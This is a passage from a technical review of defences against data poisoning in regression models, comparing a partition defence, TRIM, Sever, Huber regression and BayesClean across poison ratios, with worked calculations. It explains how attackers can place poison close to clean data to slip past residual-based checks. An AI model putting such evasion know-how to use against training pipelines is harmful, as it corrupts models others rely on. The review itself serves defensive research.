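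Random Fourier features replace the kernel with a list of p cosines:

$$z(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p}}\,\left[\cos(\omega_1\cdot x+b_1),\;\dots,\;\cos(\omega_p\cdot x+b_p)\right]$$

For the RBF kernel, the entries of each ω come from a normal distribution with variance 2γ, and each b is a random angle. The product of the cosines for two inputs is the sum of a term that depends on the difference between the inputs and a term that averages to zero over the random angles. With enough draws of ω and b, z(x)·z(x′) comes close to k(x, x′).

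Kernel ridge regression then turns into ordinary ridge regression on p new columns. With Z for the table of these columns, the weights are

$$\theta=(Z^\top SZ+\lambda I)^{-1}Z^\top Sy$$

and the matrix to invert has only p rows and columns. The cost falls to the order of Np² operations. With 10,000 samples and p = 200, that is a factor of 2,500, which matters when the ascent takes thousands of steps. A larger p approximates the kernel better but costs more.

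The whole procedure, with the published settings, is as follows:

1. Rescale every input and the target to run from 0 to 1. The clean part of each dataset had 8,000 to 10,000 samples.
2. Draw 200 random features and compute Z.
3. Set every w_i to 0, so that every membership is 0.5.
4. Fit the weighted model with λ = 0.01, compute the gradient with T = 0.5, and add 0.01 times the gradient to w. Do this 3,500 times.
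5. Round each membership to 0 or 1.
6. Fit one model to each side of the split and return both.

The draft does not give a value for γ, so anyone repeating the work has to choose one.

### What the first step does

The worked figures from here on are calculations from these formulas, not published results. An intercept-only model with no penalty shows most clearly how the ascent begins. At the start every membership is 0.5, so the prediction is the mean of all the targets. The residuals then add up to zero, the refit term disappears, and the gradient is

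$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial w_i}=\frac{T}{2N}\left(V-r_i^2\right)$$

where V is the average squared residual over all N samples. The first step admits every sample whose squared residual is below the average and pushes out the rest. With 80 clean samples at 0 and 20 poisoned ones at 1, the squared residuals are 0.04 and 0.64 and the average is 0.16, so the step separates the two groups perfectly.

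The same rule holds for any least-squares model without a penalty, because the residuals of such a fit are uncorrelated with everything the model could still adjust. A small penalty changes it only slightly. The partition defence therefore starts from much the same judgement as a single round of outlier deletion, with the average squared residual as the cutoff. That judgement is wrong in the power plant example, where the average squared residual is 185:

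| Temperature | Records | Squared residual, fit to all 500 | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | clean | 211 | pushes out |
| 10 °C | clean | 7 | admits |
| 15 °C | clean | 85 | admits |
| 20 °C | clean | 447 | pushes out |
| 35 °C | poisoned | 174 | admits |

Further steps bring the 5 °C records back but don't remove the poison. The line tilts further towards the poisoned records, their residuals shrink, and the ascent settles on a split that keeps all of them and excludes the clean records at 20 °C. That split scores roughly 700. The correct split scores 70², or 4,900, but small uphill steps from equal memberships don't lead to it. TRIM gets stuck at the same wrong split.

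### Two sides with the same score

Even a perfect search can't always identify the clean side. Suppose all the clean samples have the same target, all the poisoned targets are a distance d from it, and the model is again a constant. A model trained on either group misses every sample in the other by d, so the score is d² in both cases, whether the poison is 1% or 99% of the data.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the tags "normal" and "poison" could be swapped, and their algorithm returns a model for each side. When the poison ratio is one half or more, they use ten samples known to be clean to choose between the two models.

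Spread within the groups breaks the tie, but not helpfully. The score becomes d² plus the variance of the excluded group, so excluding the more scattered group scores higher. If d is 1, the clean samples have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the poison has none, then excluding the poison scores 1.00 and excluding the clean data scores 1.04. An attacker who uploads the same invented record hundreds of times would create this situation.

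In practice, the starting point determines the result. With a share ε of poison at distance d from the clean samples, the overall mean lies at distance εd from them. The clean samples' squared residual is ε²d², the poison's is (1 − ε)²d², and the average is ε(1 − ε)d². The clean samples are therefore below the average if and only if ε is less than one half. Starting from equal memberships thus assumes that the majority is clean, an assumption TRIM makes explicitly. When ε is exactly one half, every squared residual equals the average and the gradient is zero, so on real data the direction of the ascent would depend on noise. When ε is above one half, the ascent admits the poison.

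A flexible model makes this majority a local matter. Suppose a power plant has 400 genuine records, of which 50 are from hot summer hours, and a contractor uploads 100 invented summer records with outputs that are wrong by d. The poison ratio is 0.2 overall but two thirds among the summer records. A flexible model fits the other seasons well, and in summer it settles two thirds of the way towards the poison:

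| Records | Number | Squared residual at the start |
|---|---|---|
| genuine, other seasons | 350 | about 0 |
| genuine, summer | 50 | 0.44 d² |
| invented, summer | 100 | 0.11 d² |

The average squared residual over all 500 records is 0.07 d², so the first step excludes every summer record, genuine or invented. As records from other seasons move into the kept set, the excluded set becomes mostly summer records and its average rises towards 0.22 d². The invented records have squared residuals below that value and the genuine summer records have squared residuals above it, so the invented records return to the kept set while the genuine ones stay excluded.

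A more flexible model also creates more ties. If clean and poisoned data run alongside each other over the whole range of inputs, a model that switches between them can keep the clean samples in some parts of the range and the poison in others, and every such combination also scores about d². Lin and colleagues saw this in an artificial example with equal amounts of clean and poisoned data, where the fitted curve swung back and forth between the two. They suppressed the swings with a much larger λ, which makes the function too smooth to switch so often.

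### Why a tiny excluded set can win

The score has a more basic weakness that appears as soon as the poisoned targets vary at all. Suppose 20% of the samples in a large dataset are poisoned, and their targets are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The clean targets are all 0, and the model is a constant.

| Excluded samples | Prediction of the kept set's model | Score |
|---|---|---|
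| all the poison | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| the highest 90% of the poison | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| the highest half | 0.09 | 1.15 |
| the highest 10% | 0.18 | 1.39 |
| the highest 1% | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| one sample at 1.7 | 0.20 | 2.25 |

A value of 1.7 is 3.5 standard deviations above the centre, about where the highest of 3,000 poisoned samples would lie. A split that excludes only that sample scores more than twice as high as the correct split, but leaves nearly all the poison in the training data. The score does not reward excluding many samples. Moving the least extreme poisoned samples back into the kept set raises the average of those still excluded by more than the resulting shift in the model lowers it.

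The ascent would not stop even at the correct split. There, the bracketed term in the gradient is positive for about a sixth of the poisoned samples, those with targets below 0.8. Moving them into the kept set raises the score and makes the term positive for more samples. With unlimited time, the ascent would continue until almost every sample was in the kept set.

Lin and colleagues note that the score divides by zero if every membership is 1. The excluded set is then empty and has no average error, so the defence can never give "no poison" as its best answer. On unpoisoned power plant data, it excluded 31 of 9,000 records.

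Bao and Barzilay (2022) met related problems with a similar objective in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*. To find hidden biases in classification datasets, they search for splits in which a model trained on one part fails on the other. They warn of trivial solutions in which the training part is too small to learn from, or contains only one class while the test part contains only the other. To prevent this, they penalise splits whose training share differs from 75% and splits whose two parts have different mixes of labels.

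Their results also show that a high score is weak evidence of poison. On MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, a model's accuracy fell from 79.4% on a random split to 27.8% on the split their method found, though no attacker had touched the data. Rare but genuine conditions could have the same effect on a regression dataset. For example, the power plant's output is highest in its coldest hours. If the kept set contained none of those hours, a narrow kernel would predict outputs near 0 for them on the rescaled data, when the true values are near 1.

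Constraints like those of Bao and Barzilay would only partly help a poisoning defence. Matching the labels on both sides of the split makes little sense when the attacker has flipped or shifted them. A minimum size for the excluded set would work if it were close to the true amount of poison, but the defender would have to estimate that amount. In the example with 20% poison, a minimum of 5% would let the excluded set shrink to the highest quarter of the poison, with a score of 1.24, and leave the other three quarters in training.

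### Where the ascent starts and when it stops

Since the best-scoring split can be the wrong one, a good result depends on the ascent starting near the right split and stopping before it moves away. In the same example, the first step from equal memberships pushes out every poisoned sample above about 0.61, which is 97% of the poison, and admits all the clean samples. Rounding the memberships at that point would give a nearly perfect split, and further optimisation would make it worse.

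The sigmoid delays the damage because its slope is greatest at a membership of 0.5 and almost zero near 0 and 1. A sample with a membership of 0.01 responds about 25 times more slowly to the same bracketed term than one at 0.5. Poisoned samples whose membership falls close to 0 in the early steps can stay excluded for a long time, even though readmitting them would raise the score. The number of steps, their size and the temperature therefore affect which samples the defence excludes, as well as how fast it runs.

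The published settings leave some doubt about where the ascent stopped. The gradient formula divides by roughly half the number of samples, so with 8,000 samples or more, 3,500 plain steps of 0.01 would move the memberships no more than about 0.001 from 0.5, even for labels that are wrong by 2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The final rounding would then reproduce the first step's rule almost exactly. On unpoisoned data with normally distributed noise, that rule excludes the roughly 32% of samples whose squared residual is above average, but the published run excluded only 0.3% of the clean power plant records.

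The code behind the results therefore probably rescales the gradient, as adaptive optimisers do. If each step changed w_i by about 0.01, 3,500 steps could move it by 35, which is enough to push a membership to 0 or 1. Someone who implements the algorithm as written should expect a different defence from the one tested, and should check how far the memberships have moved before rounding them.

Zeng and colleagues explicitly build early stopping into their method. They start with every sample in the training part and stop the search after one iteration, while most samples still have high weights. With a summed loss, this first step lowers every weight, and lowers those of the worst-predicted samples most. The averaged score is undefined at that starting point because the excluded set is empty. Their task is also easier than that of the regression defence, which has to assign every sample to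 one side of the split. Zeng and colleagues need only a small clean subset for other defences to use, often less than 1% of the data, so they can take the samples with the highest weights and ignore the doubtful ones.

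## Reading the test results as the poison ratio rises

In most of its published tests, the partition defence removed nearly all the poison at ratios up to 0.4. At 0.5 it also needed a preference for smooth functions and ten samples known to be clean. It rarely found most of the random label noise at any ratio.

### What the tests compare

Lin and colleagues used four datasets:

- Stability comes from a simulated four-node power grid, and the target measures how stable the grid is.
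- DERMS contains measurements and commands from a system that manages small generators on a grid.
- House contains 28 inputs, such as kitchen humidity and the local weather, for predicting a home's appliance energy use.
- The fourth is the power plant dataset.

Each run used one attack: optimised injection, flipped labels, an added constant of 2, or random label noise. The baselines were iTRIM, Huber regression and Sever.

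The MSEs published by Lin and colleagues seem to be 100 times the actual values. Adding 2 to half of the labels should make an undefended model predict about 1 too high, giving an MSE of about 1, but Huber regression's published MSE in that test is about 100 on all four datasets. The oracle's published MSE of 0.338 on the power plant dataset is therefore probably 0.00338 on labels that run from 0 to 1, or a typical error of 4.4 MW. Their MSEs are given below as published.

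### Poison ratios from 0.1 to 0.4

Leaving out random noise, the partition defence had a recall of at least 90.6% in every test in this range. Some of the best and worst results were:

| Dataset and attack | Ratio | Partition defence, precision / recall (%) | iTRIM, precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, flipped labels | 0.3 | 100 / 100 | 98.2 / 100 |
| Stability, flipped labels | 0.4 | 100 / 100 | 10.0 / 7.4 |
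| DERMS, flipped labels | 0.4 | 97.8 / 97.8 | 99.6 / 18.5 |
| DERMS, optimised injection | 0.1 | 70.4 / 95.6 | 62.6 / 95.6 |
| Power plant, random noise | 0.1 | 90.9 / 33.3 | 93.2 / 18.4 |
| DERMS, random noise | 0.1 | 14.1 / 6.4 | 34.3 / 31.3 |
| House, random noise | 0.4 | 80.8 / 0.5 | 84.2 / 22.6 |

Precision tends to rise with the poison ratio even if a defence gets no better. Under the additive attack on the power plant data, iTRIM's precision rose from 93.2% at a ratio of 0.1 to 98.8% at 0.4, although its recall stayed at 100% and it wrongly excluded about 0.8% of the clean samples at every ratio. Precision rose because those clean samples made up a smaller share of the excluded set as the amount of poison grew.

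Those lost samples are also weak evidence of how well iTRIM classifies individual samples. The numbers it excluded match estimates of the poison amount made in steps of 0.02, as a fraction of the clean count. The true amounts were 0.111, 0.25, 0.429 and 0.667, and iTRIM's estimates were 0.12, 0.26, 0.44 and 0.68. Smaller steps would probably have closed most of the gap to the partition defence.

The two failures of iTRIM at a ratio of 0.4 are more serious. On DERMS, it stopped at a guess of the poison ratio that was far too low and excluded only about 7% of the data, nearly all of it poison. On Stability, it excluded about 30% of the data, nine tenths of it clean, which raised the poisoned share of the remaining data from 40% to about 53%. At a ratio of 0.3, iTRIM had found all the poison.

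Random noise was hard for both defences. At a ratio of 0.1, excluding DERMS samples at random would give a precision of 10%, so the partition defence's 14.1% is close to guessing. The missed noise did little damage. Even at a ratio of 0.5, every defence stayed within 0.01 of the oracle's MSE on the power plant. But the weakness of the noise doesn't fully explain the low recall, because iTRIM found about five times as much of the noise on DERMS. Clean DERMS samples have large residuals, with a typical error of about 11% of the label range compared with 6% for the power plant, so moderate noise is easier to miss among them.

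### Clean samples lost when there is no poison

A defender who cleans every dataset as a routine will often clean data that nobody has poisoned. Lin and colleagues tested this too:

| Dataset | Clean samples | Lost by partition defence | MSE | Lost by iTRIM | MSE | Oracle MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 8,000 | 253 | 0.470 | 0 | 0.449 | 0.449 |
| DERMS | 8,800 | 379 | 1.025 | 652 | 1.055 | 1.160 |
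| House | 9,800 | 101 | 0.695 | 377 | 0.723 | 0.681 |
| Power plant | 9,000 | 31 | 0.339 | 0 | 0.338 | 0.338 |

The partition defence lost between 0.3% and 4.3% of the samples. On Stability, it lost 253 clean samples without an attack but none when labels were flipped at a poison ratio of 0.1. Its score is undefined for an empty excluded set, so it has to exclude some samples even when there is no attack, and a few hundred excluded samples are not evidence of one.

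Which samples a defence discards can matter more than how many. Sever discarded 76% of every dataset, yet its MSE on the power plant dataset rose only from 0.338 to 0.344. On Stability, its MSE was 0.468, slightly better than the partition defence's 0.470, even though that defence discarded only 3%. The partition defence probably discards unusual but informative samples.

### When a better split gives a worse model

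Both defences beat the oracle on the unpoisoned DERMS data and under the additive attack. The partition defence split the data almost perfectly at every ratio from 0.1 to 0.4, so its model was practically the oracle's. At a ratio of 0.1, iTRIM had a precision of only 65.5%, but its model had a lower test MSE than the partition defence's.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that the residual at one time helps predict the residuals at nearby times. They fitted a model to each dataset and found autocorrelated residuals in DERMS and House but not in the other two. A model that treats every record separately can't represent this pattern. They cite the Gauss–Markov theorem, under which least squares is the best linear unbiased method only if the errors are uncorrelated. They think iTRIM did better because it removed the clean samples that the model was least able to represent.

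Autocorrelation alone doesn't seem to explain this, because House is autocorrelated too, and both defences did worse there than the oracle on unpoisoned data. DERMS may contain a few per cent of genuine records that follow a different relation from the rest. Diakonikolas and colleagues saw something similar on their drug design data, where every defence they tested had a lower error than the unpoisoned model when there was little poison. They suspected that a small number of natural outliers was the cause.

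The lack of autocorrelation in the power plant data also means little, because the UCI Machine Learning Repository supplies those records already shuffled, which destroys any pattern over time.

Choosing test samples at random can also make the test error misleadingly low for time series. The House readings, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Appliances Energy Prediction*, were taken every ten minutes over about four and a half months. In a random split, most test readings have training readings from just before or after them, so the test error is probably lower than it would be on next month's data.

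A defender with time-stamped data should plot the residuals in time order before cleaning. If they are autocorrelated, improving the model is better than letting the defence delete the records the model fits poorly. Lin and colleagues suggest extending their method to autoregressive models, which use earlier values of the target as inputs. But a single poisoned label would then also corrupt the inputs of the records that follow it.

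### Smooth functions when half the data are poisoned

At a ratio of exactly 0.5, neither the clean nor the poisoned data are a majority, so a defence has to separate them by the shape of the relation between inputs and labels in each group. Lin and colleagues show the problem with an artificial dataset that has one input. The clean data are 8,000 noisy points along a curve, and the attacker adds 8,000 copies with flipped labels.

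With the usual λ of 0.01, the fitted curve followed the clean data in some parts of the input range and the poison in others. Its test MSE was 27.79, which corresponds to a typical error of about half the label range.

They then raised λ to 55 while searching for the split, which suppressed most of the switching. After the search, they fitted the final model to the chosen side with λ back at 0.01, because the true curve has bends that a very smooth model would flatten. The test MSE fell to 0.093, compared with 0.085 for the oracle.

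The same change helped on the real datasets, though not equally against every attack:

| Dataset and attack at a ratio of 0.5 | MSE with λ = 0.01 | Chosen λ | MSE with chosen λ | Oracle MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant, added constant | 56.6 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| House, flipped labels | 8.78 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| DERMS, flipped labels | 25.01 | 50 | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| House, optimised injection | 22.51 | 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
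| Stability, optimised injection | 1.83 | 0.1 | 1.54 | 0.45 |

Smoothness works best when the poison follows its own simple relation over the same inputs as the clean data. Adding a constant does this by producing a shifted copy of the clean relation. Under optimised injection, the MSE remained 1.3 to 3.4 times the oracle's.

The power plant result also shows how suddenly the defence can fail. With λ = 0.01 and the additive attack, the defence split the data perfectly at a ratio of 0.4, but at 0.5 its typical error was about 57 MW, on outputs that span 75.5 MW. The tests covered no ratios in between, so the ratio at which it starts to fail is unknown.

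A preference for smooth functions assumes that the clean data follow a smooth relation. That would be a poor assumption for a plant whose output jumps when a turbine switches off at some temperature. The preference also can't show which side is clean, because a shifted copy of a smooth relation is just as smooth.

Lin and colleagues used their ten clean samples to decide this, and reported whichever side's model had the lower error on them. They also used the samples to choose λ from 0.1, 10, 50 and 100. Ten samples are plenty to distinguish a typical error of 57 MW from one of 4 MW. They are much less reliable if the poison affects only some conditions. If those conditions make up a tenth of the clean data, ten random samples will include none of them about 35% of the time.

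### When most of the data are poisoned

The partition defence tends to fit the poison when the poison ratio is above 0.5, so Lin and colleagues again used the ten clean samples to choose between the two models. This is a form of list-decodable learning, in which the learner returns several candidate models, at least one of which must be good. Lin and colleagues left out the label-flipping attack because it makes at most one poisoned copy of each clean sample and so cannot raise the ratio above 0.5.

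The additive attack remained easy to detect, with a precision of at least 99.6% and a recall of at least 99.9%. Optimised injection was harder to detect, and the published percentages can make the results look better than they are. At a ratio of 0.9 on Stability, the partition defence had a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 99.4%, but labelling every sample as poison would give a precision of 90%. The figures imply that the defence put about 83% of the clean samples on the poisoned side, and that about a quarter of the samples left on the clean side were poison.

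When poison dominates, it is more useful to look at the side of the split that is supposed to be clean. These are the figures for the power plant under optimised injection, with the last two columns calculated from the published precision and recall:

| Ratio | Defence | Precision / recall (%) | Clean samples lost | Poisoned share of the clean side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Partition defence | 79.3 / 99.4 | 39% | 1.5% |
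| 0.6 | iTRIM | 92.3 / 90.5 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.9 | Partition defence | 94.5 / 98.9 | 52% | 17% |
| 0.9 | iTRIM | 99.0 / 90.2 | 8% | 49% |

The partition defence had the lower precision but also the lower test MSE here. When nine in ten samples are poisoned, a defence that misses a tenth of the poison keeps a "clean" set that is about half poison. Discarding half of the clean samples does much less harm if thousands are left.

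On DERMS and House, iTRIM had the lower MSE under optimised injection. Lin and colleagues again point to autocorrelation, but a simpler explanation for House is that iTRIM split the data at least about as well as the other defence. Both had a recall of 99.2% or 99.3% at every ratio from 0.6 to 0.9, while iTRIM's precision was 100% and the other defence's was 98.7% to 99.9%.

At poison ratios above 0.5, the chosen values of λ were between 0.001 and 0.1, far below the 50 or 100 that often worked best at a ratio of 0.5. Strong smoothing seems necessary mainly when the clean and poisoned groups are about the same size.

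### How removal can collapse between 0.10 and 0.15

Bilgiç and colleagues tested smaller steps in the ratio, on data about abalone, cars' fuel economy and wine quality. They also included StatP, the attack that places extreme targets at extreme inputs. Their method of combining removal with protection gave these results for wine, averaged over eight runs:

| Poison ratio | Poison removed | MSE | MSE when excluding a further 15% | MSE of least squares, no defence |
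|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 4% | 0.60 | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 5% | 0.62 | 1.98 | 0.53 |

The method was given the true poison ratio and, in the second and third columns, excluded exactly as many samples as the attacker had poisoned, so its precision equals its recall. At a ratio of 0.15 both were 4%, whereas random exclusion would have given 15%. Excluding more samples made the results worse because nearly all the extra ones were clean too.

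A likely reason for the sudden change is that the trimmed problem has two competing solutions. One keeps all the clean samples. The other tilts the line to pass through a tight cluster of poisoned samples and drops the clean samples that then fit worst. The tilt raises the loss by about the same amount however many poisoned samples there are, but each one kept lowers the loss by replacing a clean sample that has a residual.

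Suppose there are 100 samples, the clean residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and tilting the line makes them 1.5 times as large. The poison fits the tilted line perfectly. The sums of absolute residuals are then:

| Poison ratio | Keeping all the clean samples | Keeping the poison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76 | 96 |
| 0.10 | 72 | 77 |
| 0.15 | 68 | 61 |
| 0.20 | 64 | 46 |

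Somewhere between a poison ratio of 0.10 and 0.15, the wrong solution starts to score better on the defence's objective than the right one. A better search wouldn't help at that point, because even the exact optimum keeps the poison.

How much poison a defence removes depends heavily on how far the poison's inputs lie from the clean data. Müller and colleagues describe StatP's poison as a few isolated clusters at the extremes, which a line can reach by tilting, with little added error on the clean samples. Flipped labels sit among the clean inputs, so a line can't move towards them without missing the clean samples there. On the wine data at a ratio of 0.15, one method removed 4% of StatP's poison but 95% of the flipped labels.

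Bilgiç and colleagues also tested a variant that fits the worst-predicted part of the kept set, but neither method was reliable on every dataset. On the car data, the variant removed 88% of StatP's poison at a ratio of 0.15, while the first method removed only 43%. But on the wine data, the variant removed only 16% even at a ratio of 0.05.

Diakonikolas and colleagues found a similar threshold on their drug design data, where an attack designed to fool simpler defences succeeded once the poison ratio reached about 5%. Most of the simpler defences then did worse than removing nothing, because they removed mostly clean samples and left the poison with more influence. Sever did much better, which suggests that checking gradients as well as residuals can help against such clusters.

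But low recall isn't always harmful. Bilgiç and colleagues also used Nopt, an attack by Wen and colleagues that tunes each new sample to increase the loss over the clean and poisoned data together. On the wine data, which are on a different scale here, the main method removed only 38% of this poison at the lowest rate and 65% at the highest. Its MSE was 0.03 at every rate, the same as without an attack, while the MSE of undefended least squares rose to 0.18. The samples it missed were evidently close enough to the clean relation to do little damage, at least to the average error. An attacker who deliberately stays close to the clean data can be more dangerous.

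### Which comparisons are fair

Some of these methods had information that others lacked:

| Method | What the researchers gave it |
|---|---|
| Partition defence below 0.5 | Fixed settings and no ratio |
| Partition defence at 0.5 and above | Ten clean samples, also used to choose λ |
| iTRIM | No ratio, but the same help as the partition defence above 0.5 |
| Huber regression | No ratio and a fixed λ |
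| Sever | A fixed setting of 0.3, whatever the true ratio |
| Methods of Bilgiç and colleagues | The true ratio, and tuning on attacks of the same kind |

The fairest comparison is between the partition defence and iTRIM at poison ratios below 0.5, since neither was given the true ratio. In that range, the partition defence was clearly better against optimised injection and flipped labels. iTRIM was better against noise on DERMS and House. Both handled the additive attack, which is easy to catch. Testing plain TRIM with the true ratio would have helped show how many of iTRIM's errors come from estimating the ratio badly.

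The comparison is unfair to Sever. In their own regression tests, Diakonikolas and colleagues ran four rounds, each removing a share of the remaining data equal to half the poison ratio. At a ratio of 0.3, that removes about 48% of the data in total. Lin and colleagues report 76%, which is what four rounds of removing 30% would discard, so they seem to have removed the full poison ratio in each round.

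At a poison ratio of exactly 0.5, Lin and colleagues give results with a chosen λ only for their own defence. They report that the other methods either were unaffected by λ or still did poorly, but don't give the figures.

Bilgiç and colleagues' summary results for StatP and flipped labels are also somewhat optimistic, because they use the better of the two kept-set sizes in each case. Choosing the wrong size more than doubled the main method's MSE in the abalone test with 10% StatP poison, and a defender without clean test data would have no reliable way to tell which size to choose.

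The two groups' MSEs aren't comparable because the datasets, models and scales all differ, but their removal rates for flipped labels are similar. At a poison ratio of 0.2, the partition defence found at least 97.9% of the poison, and the methods of Bilgiç and colleagues found at least 96%. The partition defence hasn't been tested against StatP. If its flexible model can fit StatP's poison as well as a neural network can, the defence would probably miss most of the poison, but the poison would do little harm.

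## Checking for poison that lies close to the clean data

Defences that judge samples by their residuals work best when the poison lies far from the clean data. An attacker who expects such a defence can place the poison closer. Each poisoned sample then moves the fit less but is less likely to be excluded, so the attacker compensates by adding more of them. In *Closing the BIG-LID*, Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues build this trade-off into their test attack by limiting how far each poisoned sample can move from a genuine one.

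### How the damage depends on distance

A model that predicts a single constant illustrates the trade-off between the poison's distance and its ratio. Suppose the clean targets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and every poisoned target lies a distance d above the clean mean. With a poison ratio of ε, the least-squares fit moves by εd and the MSE on clean data rises from 1 to 1 + ε²d², so an attacker who halves d must double ε to do the same damage.

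A trimming defence changes the results. The figures below are calculated for a very large dataset, where TRIM starts from a random subset and is given the exact poison ratio. The oracle's MSE is 1.

| Distance d | ε = 0.1, no defence | ε = 0.1, TRIM | ε = 0.3, no defence | ε = 0.3, TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.36 | 2.53 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
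| 5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 3.25 | 1.00 |

TRIM removes practically all the poison at a distance of 3 or more, but at 1 and 2 it leaves the model worse than no defence would. The oracle's typical error on the power plant data is about 4.4 MW, so a distance of 2 corresponds to a meter reading 8.8 MW too high. If the same proportions held there and 30% of the records had this fault, the typical error would rise to 5.1 MW without a defence and to 7.0 MW with TRIM.

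The table assumes that all the poison is at one point, which helps the attacker because a tight cluster is easy to fit. If the poisoned targets were scattered as widely as the clean ones, TRIM would lower the MSE at d = 2 and ε = 0.3 from 1.36 to about 1.08. *Finding Regression Outliers With FastRCS* (2013) likewise treats the bias of a robust fit as depending on how the outliers are arranged, as well as on their share and distance.

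Statisticians have seen the same pattern in simulations. In *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression*, Riani, Atkinson and Perrotta (2014) moved a group of outliers towards the clean data, through them and out the other side, while tracking five robust methods. In one simulation, with 100 clean samples and 30 outliers, no method had noticeable bias when the groups were far apart, but when they overlapped, the outliers corrupted the fits so much that no sample looked unusual. The paper also cites earlier work in which the bias was negligible for outliers very close to the line or far from it, and appreciable only in between.

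Least trimmed squares, the method behind TRIM, did worst when Riani and colleagues made the 30 outliers identical. The forward search usually did best. It fits a small subset, enlarges it step by step, and tests at each step whether the remaining samples are outliers. It can drop samples that it added earlier, and it doesn't need the share of outliers as an input.

Berenguer-Rico, Johansen and Nielsen (2021), in *A model where the Least Trimmed Squares estimator is maximum likelihood*, describe data for which trimming is the natural method, where all the outliers lie outside the range of the good samples. Poison inside that range violates this assumption, which is a theoretical reason for trimming's weakness here.

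### How removing clean samples makes things worse

When d = 2 and ε = 0.3, the fit without a defence is 0.6 too high. TRIM adds to this error because the 30% of the data it has to exclude is all clean, and nearly all of it lies on the side away from the poison. The excluded samples make up 43% of the clean data.

This raises the poisoned share of the kept set from 30% to 43%, which alone would put the fit 0.86 too high. It also leaves the remaining clean samples too high on average, because the low ones are gone, and this adds another 0.38. The final fit is 1.24 too high, about twice the error of the undefended model.

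Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show the same failure when fitting a straight line. In an artificial example that limited how extreme the poisoned samples could be, TRIM excluded several genuine samples and none of the poison. Its line was notably further from the clean line than the line fitted without a defence was.

Residual-based defences assume that poisoned samples have larger errors than clean ones. Carnerero Cano (2024), in *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, studies when that stops being true. He defines "poisonability" through the number of poisoned samples at which the two groups have the same mean error on the poisoned model. For the constant model above, with squared errors, this happens at

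$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{d^2}\right)$$

The threshold is 0.44 at a distance of 3 and 0.375 at a distance of 2. At a distance of 1 it is zero, so even a little poison has a smaller mean squared error than the clean data.

TRIM can fail well below this threshold because it ranks individual samples instead of comparing averages. At d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the poison has a much larger mean error than the clean data. But about 8% of the clean samples have larger residuals than the poison, and TRIM excludes those first.

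### Testing an attack that avoids detection

Most test attacks ignore the risk of detection. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give the attacker a score that rewards damage and penalises that risk. The damage is the trained model's error on validation data, and the risk depends on how the poisoned samples compare with the normal scatter around the clean model. A weight between 0 and 1 balances the two. At 1, the attacker considers only damage, while at 0.1 it mostly tries to stay hidden.

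They tested the attack on linear models with four datasets:

| Dataset | Training samples | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 |
| Appliance energy use | 9,868 | 16 |

The poisoned samples replaced clean ones at seven ratios from 0 to 0.45, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data. The defences were TRIM, Huber regression and Sever. For each, the researchers report the percentage by which it lowered the test error compared with no defence, so a negative figure means the defence raised the error.

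| Weight on damage | Error with no defence | Effect of the defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largest | Some help only at low ratios, for example below 0.15, and do harm above that |
| 0.3 | Smaller | Generally poor protection |
| 0.1 | Smallest | Most make the model worse |

Huber regression did poorly at every weight on all the datasets except appliance energy use. The first row also shows that even attackers who made no effort to hide could make some defences harmful if they supplied enough poison.

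On the loan and heart disease data, the attack raised error more in small neural networks with two hidden layers than in the linear models when there was no defence. The defences also generally helped the networks less.

Part of the harm may come from how the researchers set up the defences. They had TRIM and Sever reject 40% of the data whatever the true poison ratio, because they were testing ratios up to 0.45. At a ratio of 0.05, this discards at least 37% of the clean samples. At 0.45, the kept set would be 8% poison even with a perfect ranking. A defender with a better estimate of the ratio would probably do better at both low and high ratios.

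TRIM can miss poison even when it is given the exact number of poisoned samples. In another artificial example from Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, this began at a poisoning ratio of about 0.24. They think the poison had by then pulled the model so far that the clean samples' mean error was close to or above the poison's.

### BayesClean: a cutoff that widens with the poison

Their own defence, BayesClean, uses a Bayesian linear model. Instead of one set of weights, such a model gives a probability distribution over weights, so each prediction comes with its own variance. The defence works as follows:

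1. Fit the Bayesian model to all the data. The fit also estimates 1/β, the variance of the noise in the targets.
2. For each sample with inputs x, compute the mean prediction μ and the predictive variance σ² = 1/β + xᵀΣx. The first term is the noise. The second is the uncertainty about the weights, where Σ is their covariance matrix.
3. Keep the sample if its target is within 0.5σ of μ. Flag it for inspection if it is between 0.5σ and 1.5σ away, and reject it if it is further away.
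4. Train the final model on the kept set.

In the tests, the researchers excluded the flagged samples as well.

BayesClean needs neither a trusted set nor the poison ratio, because its cutoff comes from the data. It estimates the noise from the residuals, so poison that conflicts with the clean data makes σ larger. This widens the band around the predictions, and more of the clean samples stay inside it. If the noise variance were fixed in advance, more samples could only narrow the predictive variance. The multiples 0.5 and 1.5 were the same for every dataset and poison ratio.

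Related work in statistics supports erring towards a high estimate of the normal scatter. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) examines methods that limit the influence of very large residuals. Some of these methods tolerate more outliers when the defender's estimate is too high, and can break down completely when it is too low.

The printed rule in step 3 needs a correction. It compares the size of the target, |y|, with |μ + 0.5σ|, rather than the distance |y − μ| with 0.5σ. With a prediction of −1 and a σ of 0.5, it would reject a sample whose target is exactly −1. The paper describes a band around the prediction, so the rule was presumably meant to use the distance.

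### Where BayesClean helps

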